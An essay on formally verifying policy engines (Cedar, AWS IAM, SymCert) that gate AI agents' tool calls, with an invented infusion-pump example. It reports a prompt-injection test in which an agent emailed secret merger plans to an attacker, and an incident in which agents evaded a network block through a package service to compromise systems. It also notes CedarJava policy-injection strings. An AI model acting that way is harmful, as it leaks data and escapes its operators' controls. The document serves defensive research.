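# Formal verification of policy engines for safety-critical AI: what level of assurance is achievable

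## What a policy engine does and what can be proved about it

A policy engine is a program that takes a proposed action, the relevant facts and a set of written rules, and returns either permit or deny. Organizations have long used such engines to decide which employees may open which files. Developers now also use them to check the actions of AI agents, which are language models whose output can trigger software tools to send an email, issue a refund or change a setting on a machine. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced the general release of one such engine in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

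Formal verification means proving by mathematical logic that a model or program has a stated property for all the inputs the proof covers. Nobody has an exact specification of what a large language model will do with an arbitrary text, so little can be proved about it. A policy engine is a far smaller program whose rules have exact meanings. How much proof a deployment needs depends on its criticality, which is how severe the harm would be if the function failed. Safety engineers in aviation and industry already ask for more evidence as that harm grows.

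### The path of a tool call

A language model can act on the world only by writing tool calls, each consisting of a tool's name and some arguments. Ordinary software around the model carries out these calls. The enforcement point is the part of that software that intercepts each call, sends it to the policy engine and blocks it if the engine returns deny.

In AWS's product, the enforcement point is a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a refund. The gateway receives an identity token for a user named "refund-agent" and a tool call to refund 450 dollars on order 12345. It combines them into a request that records the user, the tool, the gateway and the call's arguments. The engine checks this request against all its policies, which are rules or sets of rules in a language the engine can evaluate (AWS uses its own, Cedar). One policy permits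 refund-agent to refund amounts below 500 dollars and no policy forbids this refund, so the engine returns permit and the gateway forwards the call. The engine returns deny if no permit policy matches a request, or if any forbid policy matches it, even if permit policies also match.

An engine needs more than the request itself to apply rules that depend on earlier events. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor named FORGE that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph showing which events may have influenced which. When an agent attempts an action, FORGE suspends the call, finds the message that led to it and waits until the graph includes everything that came before. It then gathers facts about the action, the authenticated user and the relevant part of the graph, and the engine derives what follows from them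 under the rules. If a denial follows, FORGE blocks the action and returns an explanation, which the agent can use to try something else. If only a permission follows, FORGE releases the action. If neither follows, a default applies. The median check took less than a millisecond on a customer-service benchmark.

A monitor that keeps running totals must also avoid counting actions that were blocked. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes the state that a tool call would produce, tests that state against the policy, and discards it if the call is blocked.

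### Why the engine stands outside the model

Writing the rules into the model's instructions is simpler than enforcing them with a policy engine, but the model may not follow them. Palumbo and colleagues tested this approach with an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent had access to classified files and an email tool, and was instructed not to leak data. It had to summarize a document containing planted text disguised as a mandatory compliance audit. In all five trials, it emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker. When FORGE enforced information-flow rules, the agent leaked nothing in any trial. Five trials on one small model are too few to estimate rates reliably, but the researchers also ran AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. There, adding FORGE to a prompt-based defence cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the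 share of harmless tasks the agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

Instructions fail in this way because a language model receives them in the same stream as the text it is working on, so an attacker who controls part of that text can imitate them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore treats the model as an untrusted party that cannot be responsible for enforcing its own limits. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that using a second language model as a judge reintroduces the weakness, because the judge's input contains the text of the action it has to judge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that nobody can prove such a judge applies the intended policy consistently, because no formal specification exists of which actions it would deny after which histories.

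The idea of an outside check comes from a problem the US Air Force had around 1970, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of a panel that assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could run any program at all. The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of authorized uses. It set three conditions:

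- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since its checks are worthless if the user can alter them.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have required a complete analysis of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too many. Anderson also had little faith in hiring experts to break in, because if they failed, the security of the system would still be unknown.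 This is a reason to want proof, and it applies equally to an AI agent that has behaved properly in every test so far.

Designers of agent monitors now claim that their systems meet Anderson's conditions. In *Causality Laundering* (2026), the monitor is a separate process through which every tool call passes. The claim that it is always invoked holds "under the deployment model", meaning if an operator has installed it as the only path to the tools. *Ring-0 by Default* states this caveat more generally, saying that an outside check is impossible to bypass only on the path it covers. Anderson listed other assumptions behind the reference monitor concept, including reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

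### An invented example: the infusion pump

This example is invented and its numbers have no clinical meaning. A hospital gives an AI agent a tool that reprograms infusion pumps, which deliver a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Each proposal names the nurse for whom the agent is acting, the patient, the drug, a rate in milligrams per hour, and an amount after which the pump stops. A new program replaces whatever remained of the old one. The hospital has four rules:

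- Permit the change if the nurse is assigned to the patient.
- Forbid it if the rate is above 10 mg per hour.
- Forbid it if the patient's record lists an allergy to the drug.
- Forbid it if the amount of the drug given in the past 24 hours plus the new amount is above 100 mg.

As in the AWS product, a matching forbid rule overrides the permit rule, and the engine denies any request that matches no rule. Suppose the agent proposes 6 mg per hour until the pump has delivered 30 mg. The patient has received 64 mg in the past 24 hours, and their only recorded allergy is to penicillin, which is not the drug in the pump.

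| Rule | Facts for this request | Does the rule match? |
|---|---|---|
| Permit: assigned nurse | The nurse is on the patient's list | Yes |
| Forbid: rate above 10 | 6 mg per hour | No |
| Forbid: recorded allergy | Penicillin only | No |
| Forbid: 24-hour total above 100 | 64 + 30 = 94 mg | No |

The engine returns permit. If the agent had proposed 40 mg, the total would have been 104 mg and the engine would have returned deny, whoever the nurse was.

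A property worth proving covers every request, not just one evaluated by hand. Let *G* be the amount that the engine reads as given in the past 24 hours, and let *q* be the proposed amount. The property is that for every possible request and every possible set of facts, if the decision is permit, then *G* + *q* ≤ 100. This holds because if *G* + *q* is above 100, the dose rule matches, and a matching forbid rule overrides any permit, so the decision is deny. The proof doesn't depend on the permit rule, so the property would still hold if the hospital added more permit rules, say for emergency physicians.

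The hospital wants no patient to receive more than 100 mg of the drug in any 24 hours. This is an invariant, a statement that must hold in every state the system can reach. It follows from the property provided that *G* is what the patient actually received, the pump stops at *q*, and the drug has no other way into the patient. Any 24-hour window that ends while the new program is running then contains at most *G* from before the change and at most *q* from after it. The three conditions are facts about the hospital that no analysis of the four rules can establish.

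### Five claims behind a guarantee

A guarantee about what an agent can do in the world rests on five claims:

1. Engine correctness: the running engine returns the decision that the definition of the policy language prescribes.
2. Policy correctness: the policies satisfy a stated formal property.
3. Intent: the property expresses what the owner of the system means.
4. Complete mediation: no action reaches the world without passing the enforcement point.
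5. True facts and effects: the facts the engine reads are true, and permitted actions have the effects that the policy's authors assumed.

Any of these can fail while the other four hold. Engine correctness fails, for example, if the policies are right but a programming error makes the pump engine stop at the first rule that matches. The engine then finds that the nurse is assigned, returns permit and never reaches the forbid rules.

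Policies usually become incorrect through an edit. Suppose someone adds a condition to the dose rule so that it forbids a change only if the total is above 100 mg *and* the rate is above 5 mg per hour. The rule is now weaker, although its extra condition makes it look stricter. It allows 90 mg at 4 mg per hour for the patient who has already had 64 mg. AWS's account of why it chose Cedar gives a similar example. A policy permitted bulk discounts unless the order contained limited-edition products, and an added condition narrowed the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The edited policy allowed a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition units, which the old policy had blocked.

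It is harder to check whether a policy matches what people intended. Suppose the hospital wanted to limit a patient's opioids to 100 mg in total, but the rule and the proved property both apply the limit to each drug separately. A patient could then receive 90 mg of each of two opioids, and every proof would remain valid. Such mismatches become more likely when a language model translates written instructions into formal rules, because, as Palumbo and colleagues warn, it may omit a clause or misstate a condition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend for their meaning on context, which formal policy languages cannot express, and it treats verifying intent as an open research problem.

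Complete mediation fails if the pump also accepts commands from a maintenance page on the hospital network and the agent has a web browser. A similar failure occurred in the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections for agents in its internal evaluations but had left them a shared service for fetching software packages. The agents got that service to make outside requests for them, then compromised systems at both companies. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain that complete mediation is especially hard to achieve with agents because one action can set off effects in other tools, in agents to which the first agent has delegated work, and in outside services. Complete mediation can also fail through a configuration mistake, such as leaving the AWS engine in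 its log-only mode, which is meant for testing and records every decision but blocks nothing.

The engine's record of the dose can be incomplete. A nurse may have given the patient 20 mg by hand and not yet recorded it, so the engine reads 64 mg when the true total is 84 mg. If it then permits another 30 mg, the true total reaches 114 mg. The limit can also fail if two agents each propose 30 mg for the same patient on two pumps at the same moment. The engine reads 64 mg in both checks and permits both doses, bringing the total to 124 mg. Zhou and Zhang mention Bounded Agents, a system for tracking shared limits. To rule out this timing problem, its guarantee assumes that the monitor decides on one request at a time.

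The source of the facts a policy engine checks matters as much as their accuracy. In AWS's discount example, the customer's status comes from the identity token, which the language model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. Letting the model supply the quantity is harmless because the tool will use exactly the number that the engine checked, but letting it supply the dose a patient has already had would not be. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a Cedar policy on the gateway can read only the caller's identity, the arguments of the tool call and signals from content filters. If the patient's 24-hour total were one of those arguments, the engine would be checking a number that the agent had written. A hospital would have to get the total from its own records or use a temporal policy, whose decision depends on earlier events in the trace (the ordered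 record of actions and results in one run).

Published guarantees tend to cover some of the five claims and assume the rest. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action the policy denies will execute, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the facts are faithful. They leave the correctness of the policy to its author. The 0.9% of AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded therefore either used actions the rules permitted or got through because one of those two assumptions failed.

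### Proofs, solvers and tests

Mathematics is most useful for engine correctness and policy correctness, because programs and policies are both texts with exact meanings. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software in which people or programs write proofs that a small kernel checks. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the statement it proves, but needs to read that statement carefully.

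Proving things about production code is laborious, so many teams prove them about a simpler model and then compare the code with the model by differential random testing, which runs both on many generated inputs and checks whether their answers agree. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how engineers modeled the Cedar policy language in Lean, proved its main properties, and tested the production code against the model. Both the proofs and the tests exposed subtle bugs before release. Anderson had asked for much the same in 1972, a proof that the model is secure and then a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to it. Random testing gives only evidence of that correspondence, because it misses any disagreement on an input it did not generate.

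The usual tool for checking policies is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a logical formula over numbers, strings, sets and similar data. To check the pump property, an analyst uses the solver to search for a request that the rules permit and for which *G* + *q* is above 100. If no such request exists, the property holds for every request the rules permit. With the edited dose rule, the solver would find one, such as a rate of 4, a past dose of 64 and a new amount of 90, which would show the analyst what had gone wrong. On some formulas, solvers can run forever or stop without an answer. *Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar's designers restricted the language so that its policies translate into formulas for which a solver can always reach an answer.

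Such an analysis is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not, and complete if it never reports a violation that cannot occur. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete mediation. Soundness matters more for safety, but it is easy to achieve without producing a usable analysis, since an analysis that rejects every policy is sound.

The trusted computing base is everything outside the proof that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the monitor in it. A proof about the monitor's code removes that code from the trusted computing base but adds the proof checker. In the hospital, the trusted computing base would still include the compiler, the gateway, the patient record, the clock used to measure the past 24 hours, and the software inside the pump.

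## Cedar and AWS IAM: two verified authorization engines

Two teams at AWS have used proof to support engine correctness, the first of the five claims behind a guarantee, for engines in commercial use. They connected the proof to the running code differently. The Cedar team proved properties of a small model and checks the production code against it with random tests. The other team maintains the engine behind AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), which controls access to customers' cloud resources. This team proved an implementation correct and then translated it into production code.

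### How Cedar reaches a decision

A Cedar policy consists of an effect (permit or forbid), a scope and optional conditions. The scope names the principals (the users or programs that make requests), actions and resources the policy applies to. The conditions can use attributes of the principal and the resource, and a context record in which the application puts facts about the request, such as the time. In *Cedar*, users, groups and resources are all entities in a hierarchy. The expression `principal in Team::"admin"` is true for members of the admin team and of any team below it.

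The dose limit of the invented infusion pump would look like this in Cedar, if the hospital's software put the past dose and the new amount into the context record:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"SetProgram", resource)
when { context.given + context.amount > 100 };
```

The engine has an evaluator, which works out whether one policy matches a request, and an authorizer, which combines the results for all the policies into a decision. A third component, the validator, checks a policy for certain mistakes when somebody writes or changes it.

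Cedar has no general loops, and a policy cannot read files, use the network or change any data. These restrictions make the language easier to reason about and the engine fast. On randomly generated inputs for three sample applications, *Cedar* reports that its authorizer was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, two other open-source policy languages.

### What the team proved in Lean

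The team modeled all three components in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so the same text can run as a program and serve as the subject of proofs. *How We Built Cedar* lists the properties that the team proved about the model:

- A request needs an explicit permit.
- A matching forbid policy overrides any permit.
- Order makes no difference. The authorizer returns the same decision whatever order it takes the policies in, and duplicates change nothing.
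- Leaving out irrelevant policies is safe. To save time, the engine can evaluate only the policies whose scope could fit the request, and the decision is the same as if it had evaluated them all.
- Every function in the model terminates.
- The validator is sound. If it accepts a policy, evaluating that policy never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user or reading an attribute that does not exist. This assumes that the request and the stored facts conform to the schema, in which developers declare the application's entity types, their attributes and the permitted shapes of requests.

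In logic, the rule that forbid overrides permit reads:

∀ *P*, *r*, *E*: (∃ *p* ∈ *P*: effect(*p*) = forbid ∧ matches(*p*, *r*, *E*)) → decision(*P*, *r*, *E*) = deny

Here *P* is any set of policies, *r* any request and *E* any collection of entities. The proof follows from the definition of the authorizer, which collects the matching forbid and permit policies and returns permit only if it finds no matching forbid and at least one matching permit. A single matching forbid policy therefore forces a denial. The earlier argument that the pump rules keep *G* + *q* at or below 100 used this step.

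*How We Built Cedar* gives the size of each part in lines of code:

| Part | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The Cedar team wrote the production engine in Rust and uses only the safe part of the language, which lets the compiler rule out many memory errors. The Rust code is much longer than the model because it includes optimizations, helpful error messages and features that the model leaves out. The figures date from early 2024, and Cedar has since gained features, including support for dates and times in April 2025.

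Most of the proof effort went into showing that the validator is sound. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that this proof took 18 person-days, which is little work for a theorem about every possible policy. The evaluator has few proofs because the team had no earlier definition to prove it against. Its Lean code defines what `in` or `+` means in Cedar, so people can only read the code and judge whether it gives the meaning they want.

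Trusting these proofs also requires trusting Lean's proof-checking kernel. Lean's *Test "cedar"* reports the results of running 36 proof checkers on the whole Cedar development. Lean's official checker accepted it, as did 22 others. Several of the rest appear to have run out of time or memory. If the official kernel had wrongly accepted a Cedar proof, most of those 22 would have had to make a matching mistake.

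### Errors in a forbid rule

The soundness of Cedar's validator matters more for safety because of how Cedar handles errors. If evaluating a policy causes an error, the engine ignores that policy and decides using the others. Ignoring a permit policy is harmless because it can only lead to more denials, but ignoring a forbid policy can allow a request that the policy was meant to block.

Suppose the hospital's record system is down and the software leaves `given` out of the context record. Evaluating the dose rule then causes an error, so the engine ignores that rule. The permit rule for assigned nurses still matches, so the engine permits the new dose. Every theorem in the list remains true, because a forbid policy overrides a permit only if the forbid policy evaluates to true.

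The validator catches this if the schema declares `given` optional. It rejects any policy that reads an optional attribute without first checking that the attribute is present. But the obvious repair is unsafe. The condition `context has given && context.given + context.amount > 100` passes the validator, and it is false when the past dose is missing, so the engine again permits the dose. The safe version reverses the test:

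```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"SetProgram", resource)
unless { context has given && context.given + context.amount <= 100 };
```

If the schema instead makes `given` required, the original rule passes validation, but the soundness theorem covers only requests that include `given`. The application has to reject the others before they reach the authorizer.

The validator cannot distinguish the safe repair from the unsafe one, because both are free of type errors. Distinguishing them requires analyzing what the policies permit, and *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents verified tools for this.

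### Testing the Rust engine against the model

The theorems do not directly cover the Rust code that applications run. *How We Built Cedar* explains why the team accepted this gap. The team could have written the whole engine in Lean and deployed the C code that Lean's compiler generates, but few engineers know Lean, debugging generated C is hard, and a fault in the Lean compiler could have created a security hole. Tools for proving Rust code correct could not yet handle much of Rust's standard library. The team therefore combined proofs about the model with differential random testing of the Rust code, an approach it calls verification-guided development. AWS does not release a new version of Cedar unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

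Each test needs policies, entities and a request. One of the team's generators creates a schema first, then entities that conform to it, and then policies and requests that use those entities. If these were generated independently, most of the policies would refer to attributes or entities that do not exist, and the tests would exercise little except error handling. Another generator uses valid names but allows type errors in the conditions, to test error handling as well. The team runs each kind of test for six hours every day, which produces millions of inputs for most of them.

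Although one generator reached every line of the code, 35.5% of the conditions it produced in a typical run were just "true" or "false", which tests almost nothing. The team added another generator that builds expressions of all types, and 9.7% of its Boolean expressions were trivial in this way.

By early 2024, random testing had found 21 bugs. Ten came from disagreements between the Rust code and the model. The other 11 came from tests of the Rust code alone, such as printing a policy, parsing the text and checking that the result matched the original. Some disagreements revealed mistakes in the model, which at one point rejected a valid internet address. In another case, the model and the Rust code computed string length differently because nobody had settled whether to count bytes, character codes or visible characters, and the team dropped the feature.

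Proof attempts revealed four more bugs, all in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed this bug because the generators were very unlikely to produce such an input. It came to light because Lean requires a proof that every recursive function terminates.

*How We Built Cedar* also lists nine bugs that the random tests missed. Three required inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed policies or schemas that the generators did not systematically create, and three were in programming interfaces that the tests did not call. The most serious was an incorrect Rust implementation of `in`, the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group. Role-based policies depend on this operator, and the model included it. The team fixed the bug before publishing Cedar's code, but for a time the Rust engine was wrong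 even though every theorem was true and millions of tests passed.

### Security advisories up to 2026

Published advisories record problems found after release. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, has entries from 2026 for two packages that connect applications to the Rust engine. They are CedarJava, which lets Java programs call the engine, and a package for Express, a web server framework.

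OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes a flaw in how CedarJava sends requests to the Rust engine. The request format reserves certain names to mark a reference to an entity, but CedarJava did not stop applications from using those names in ordinary data. An attacker who could choose field names, for example in request headers, could make the engine treat a plain record as an entity. A language model could do the same if an agent gateway copied field names from its tool calls. The proofs did not cover the flawed code, which runs before the engine receives the request.

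Another CedarJava function turned values into policy text without escaping special characters. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026), an attacker who controlled such a value could add `|| true` to the condition of a permit policy to make it unconditional, or `&& false` to that of a forbid policy to disable it. This flaw was also outside the proof, and the engine would have correctly evaluated the altered policy. The Cedar security guide warns developers against building policies by joining strings and recommends templates instead.

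The flaw in the Express package was at the enforcement point, again outside the proof. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) gives the example of an application in which only administrators may list all users, at `/users`, while any logged-in user may view one user, at `/users/` followed by an identifier. When somebody requested `/users/?x=1`, the package took `?x=1` for an identifier and sent Cedar a request to view one user, which Cedar permitted. Express ignores everything after the question mark when it chooses which code to run, so it listed all the users. Complete mediation failed because Cedar had not checked the action that ran. Every gateway for AI agents must similarly translate a tool call into an authorization request, and can make the same kind of mistake.

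CedarJava also had a function for comparing entity identifiers, again outside the part covered by the proofs, that returned false when it compared an identifier with itself. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-55771* explains that this did not affect Cedar's decisions, which the Rust engine computes, but could mislead applications that made such comparisons themselves. Mondoo lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10, the same score that OSV gives the two other CedarJava flaws, so the score is a poor guide to how a flaw affects authorization.

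A flaw in Cedar's Go implementation did lead to wrong decisions. Aikido (2026), a security company, reported that this implementation read time-zone offsets the wrong way round, so a policy with an expiry time could grant access too early or for too long. The mistake was in the engine's own logic, but the Go engine is kept in a separate repository from the Rust one, and neither the Lean proofs nor the Rust comparison tests cover it. Deployers who rely on Cedar being verified therefore need to check which implementation they are running.

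The proofs are about a Lean model that applications do not run, so none of these five flaws could have been in the proved part. It is more informative that none was in the Rust evaluator, authorizer or validator, which the team tests against that model.

### Why the Cedar team left Dafny

The Cedar team wrote its original model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer states what must be true before and after each function runs, and the verifier turns these statements into formulas that an SMT solver can often prove without help. In October 2023 the team proposed moving to Lean, in *Port Cedar formalization to Lean*. Dafny had worked well for simple properties of the authorizer, but the soundness proof for the validator needed so much detail that the automation was of little use.

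The Dafny proofs were also brittle. Shah's *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* describes how small changes to the program, or minor updates to Dafny or its solver, made the verifier run out of time. In Lean the programmer spells out the steps, so the proofs are more stable but longer. The validator proofs grew from 3,110 lines to 4,686, but the time to check all the proofs fell from 519 seconds to 185.

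The biggest gain was in testing. Shah found that the Lean model took 4 or 5 microseconds to process a test request, compared with more than 3,300 for the Dafny model. The team tests for a fixed number of hours a day, so a faster model lets it run more tests. The two versions are not quite equivalent, because the team simplified the validator's type rules during the move.

### A Dafny replacement for the IAM engine

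The IAM team stayed with Dafny and proved far more about its code. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe the project in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025). The existing engine, written in Java, served more than 200 AWS services and handled over a billion requests per second. It combined policies the same way Cedar does. After about a decade of changes, engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that the next one would not alter decisions for an existing customer. The team spent four years on a verified replacement. About a third of that time went to specification, proofs and implementation, the next third to compilation, and the last third to testing.

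No exact definition of the old engine's behaviour existed, so the team read the Java code and documentation and wrote a specification that could run as a program. They then tested it against the old engine. Random policies and requests almost never match, so nearly all requests end in denial. The engineers therefore wrote generators by hand that made matches likely. These tests exposed 13 differences, which the team corrected. The team also proved 52 lemmas, or small theorems, about the specification. One states that a matching deny always overrides any allow, and another that two consecutive asterisks in a text pattern match exactly the same text as one.

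The specification is written for clarity rather than speed. Its definition of pattern matching, for example, can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the text. The engineers wrote a second Dafny program for production, in which pattern matching takes time that grows only with the square of the length. For each function in the specification, this program has a method and a proof that the method returns the same value as the function on every input. Such a proof would fail if the method contained a mistake like the one Cedar's tests missed in `in`, however rare the inputs that trigger it.

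| Part of the IAM engine | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Dafny specification and proofs | 11,570 |
| Dafny descriptions of Java's libraries | 1,557 |
| Dafny implementation | 2,751 |
| Generated Java | 3,303 |

Chakarov and colleagues put the ratio of specification and proof to implementation at about 5 to 1. Like the Cedar team, they had trouble with brittle proofs. Most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team moved verification to a standard cloud environment, added automatic warnings about unstable proofs, and rewrote the worst ones so that the solver had less to work out. The rewriting lengthened the proofs in the text-handling module from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of conditions the team classed as brittle fell from 41 to 4.

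The production system needed Java, and Dafny's standard compiler produces Java that is slow and hard to read. The team wrote its own compiler, which translates a restricted part of Dafny almost line by line, so engineers who knew authorization but not Dafny could review the Java. Nobody proved this compiler correct. The team compared its output with that of Dafny's standard compilers on randomly generated programs, which revealed several bugs, and ran a separate tool on the generated Java to rule out four common kinds of error.

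### Comparison on live traffic

Throughout 2023, the new engine ran beside the old one in production. Only the old engine's decisions took effect, and software compared them with the new engine's. The team began with 0.1% of requests and raised the share to 100% as disagreements became rarer.

This exposed seven mismatches, all due to the specification. In one case the team had simplified it by dropping milliseconds from dates and times, because they reasoned that a policy change can take seconds to spread across AWS anyway. The old engine kept the milliseconds, which sometimes changed the decision. Chakarov and colleagues found no faults in the proofs or tools at this stage, but the proofs had shown agreement with a specification that was slightly wrong.

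The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10<sup>15</sup> requests. AWS put it into service in early 2024 and ran the old engine in the background for another month, then switched the old engine off after finding no differences. The new engine was about three times as fast, and average response time fell by 65% across services. On four busy services, the 99.9th-percentile response time fell by 85%. Amazon made these measurements itself and did not publish absolute times.

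At a billion requests per second, the 10<sup>15</sup> comparisons equal less than 12 days of traffic. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here that bound is 3 in 10<sup>15</sup>, which at this rate allows the engines to disagree about once every four days. Real requests also repeat one another, and an attacker may send one that no customer ever has. The proof that the Dafny implementation follows the specification covers such requests, but the evidence that the specification matches the old engine is weakest for them.

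Using agreement with the old engine as a standard of correctness protects customers whose policies depend on existing behaviour, but it also preserves any mistake in the old engine that neither the documentation nor the 52 lemmas contradict.

### What each method leaves unproved

Chakarov and colleagues argue that their method gives more assurance than Cedar's that the running code matches its specification, and they are right about the core logic. Only tests link Cedar's model to its Rust code, and the `in` bug shows that the tests can miss a fault in a central operation. For IAM, a proof covers the step from specification to code, and the unproved step is a mostly line-by-line translation into readable Java.

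The IAM proof relies on more tools and assumptions than Cedar's. It requires trust in Dafny's verifier and the SMT solver behind it, which are much larger programs than Lean's kernel. The Java compiler and runtime are also unproved, as are the 1,557 lines that describe Java's libraries, which Dafny accepts as axioms. One of these lines, for example, states that a certain operation appends one list to another. If such a line were wrong, the proofs would still pass and the engine could return a wrong decision, which only testing or review would catch. By contrast, the proofs for seL4, an operating-system kernel, extend down to machine code.

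Neither proof covers the code that converts text into data structures. Cedar's parser has no Lean model, partly because the team was unsure what could usefully be proved about a parser. The verified IAM function receives policies and requests that other code has already turned into Java objects. A fault like the one in CedarJava's message format could therefore cause either engine to return a wrong decision without contradicting any theorem.

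The two methods also depend on different circumstances. IAM's team had a working engine to compare with and a billion real requests per second. A new engine for hospital pumps would have no predecessor, and at a thousand program changes a day it would take almost three years to receive a million real requests. Its developers would have to rely on generated inputs, as Cedar's do, or prove that the production code itself meets a specification that no live traffic had tested.

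## SymCert: proving that Cedar policies meet a requirement

An engine that implements its policy language correctly will still enforce a mistaken policy, so policy correctness, the second claim behind a guarantee, needs its own proof. Cedar's validator cannot provide that proof, because it accepts both the safe and the unsafe repair of the pump's dose rule. SymCert, the framework Torlak describes, translates a question about Cedar policies into a formula for an SMT solver, then translates the solver's result back into an answer about the policies. A mistake in either translation could make a dangerous policy look safe, so SymCert includes Lean proofs that both translations are correct.

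### From a policy to a counterexample

Torlak's running example is an online learning platform. One policy lets every user take introductory computer science courses:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"take", resource in Category::"CS")
when { resource.level == "100" };
```

The schema declares users, courses and categories. Every course has a level, and both courses and categories can belong to categories. The "denies-all" analysis checks whether a set of policies denies every request that fits the schema. An administrator might run it to confirm that an emergency policy blocks everything, or to catch a permit policy whose conditions contradict each other. The policy above permits some requests, so the analysis should find one of them.

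First, the symbolic compiler translates the policy into a formula, with unknowns in place of the request and the stored data. Let *r* be the unknown course, level(*r*) its level, and above(*x*) the set of all categories that contain *x*, directly or through other categories. The policy permits the request if:

CS ∈ above(*r*) ∧ level(*r*) = "100"

The condition on the action disappears because the analysis treats each combination of action, user type and resource type separately, and here the action is always "take". With several policies, a component called the symbolic authorizer would combine their formulas using the engine's own rule for permits and forbids.

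The solver could satisfy this formula with impossible data, such as a category that contains itself. The hierarchy enforcer therefore adds two constraints:

CS ∉ above(CS)

CS ∈ above(*r*) → above(CS) ⊆ above(*r*)

The first prevents CS from containing itself. The second means that a course in CS is also in every category that contains CS.

If no values satisfied all three formulas, the policy would deny every request. Here the solver finds some, in the form of lookup tables that cover every conceivable course and category. These values obey the constraints on CS, but they place another category, All, inside itself. The counterexample extractor repairs this. It keeps the solver's values for the entities that the policy looks up, which are the course and CS, and puts every other entity in no category:

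| Entity | Categories above it in the solver's model | Categories above it after repair |
|---|---|---|
| The course "Lean 101" | CS, All | CS, All |
| CS | All | All |
| All | All | None |

The repair cannot change the decision, because the policy never looks up what contains All. The extractor then collects the finite set of entities that appear in the policy, the request and the tables, and writes them out as an ordinary Cedar request with its data. In this request, a user named Alice asks to take Lean 101, a level-100 course in CS. Anyone can run the request through the engine and see that it returns permit.

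### Why the question is decidable

A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. Several policy languages are based on Datalog, a query language. *Cedar* notes that it is undecidable whether two Datalog programs always give the same results. The restrictions on Cedar's language avoid this problem.

Cedar conditions contain no loops, so the compiler can translate each one, part by part, into a finite formula. Every value also has a type that solvers can handle. Integers become sequences of 64 bits, entities and records become structures with fixed fields, and text and sets use the solver's built-in types. The translation works only for policies without type errors, so Cedar's Lean code runs the type checker on each policy first.

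The entity hierarchy was harder to encode. No entity may contain itself, and if a team belongs to a department, the team's members belong to the department too. Written for all entities, these rules are:

∀*x*: *x* ∉ above(*x*)

∀*x*, *y*: *y* ∈ above(*x*) → above(*y*) ⊆ above(*x*)

The quantifier ∀ ("for all") ranges here over infinitely many possible entities. Adding these formulas makes the problem undecidable, but leaving the rules out causes false alarms. *Cedar* gives the example of a condition that is true only if team A is in team B and team B is in team A. No valid hierarchy satisfies it, but a solver without the rules would place each team in the other and report a counterexample.

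The solution depends on the fact that a policy without loops can look up only a limited number of entities, which it names directly or through expressions such as `resource.owner`. These entities are the policy's footprint. The enforcer applies the two rules only to the footprint, a step known as grounding. For the two teams, the resulting constraints include:

A ∉ above(A)

B ∈ above(A) → above(B) ⊆ above(A)

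If the solver places each team above the other, above(B) contains A. By the second constraint, above(A) then also contains A, which contradicts the first constraint. The constraints therefore rule out the false alarm without any quantifier. Grounding leaves the rest of the hierarchy unconstrained, which is why the solver could put All inside itself in the course example.

### What the theorems guarantee

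Let *C* be a set of policies, and let *S* be every combination of request and stored data that fits the schema for one action, one type of user and one type of resource. If the solver is correct, the denies-all analysis has two properties:

- Soundness: if the analysis reports that *C* denies everything, then *C* denies every well-formed member of *S*.
- Completeness: if the analysis reports a counterexample, then the counterexample is a well-formed member of *S*, and *C* permits it.

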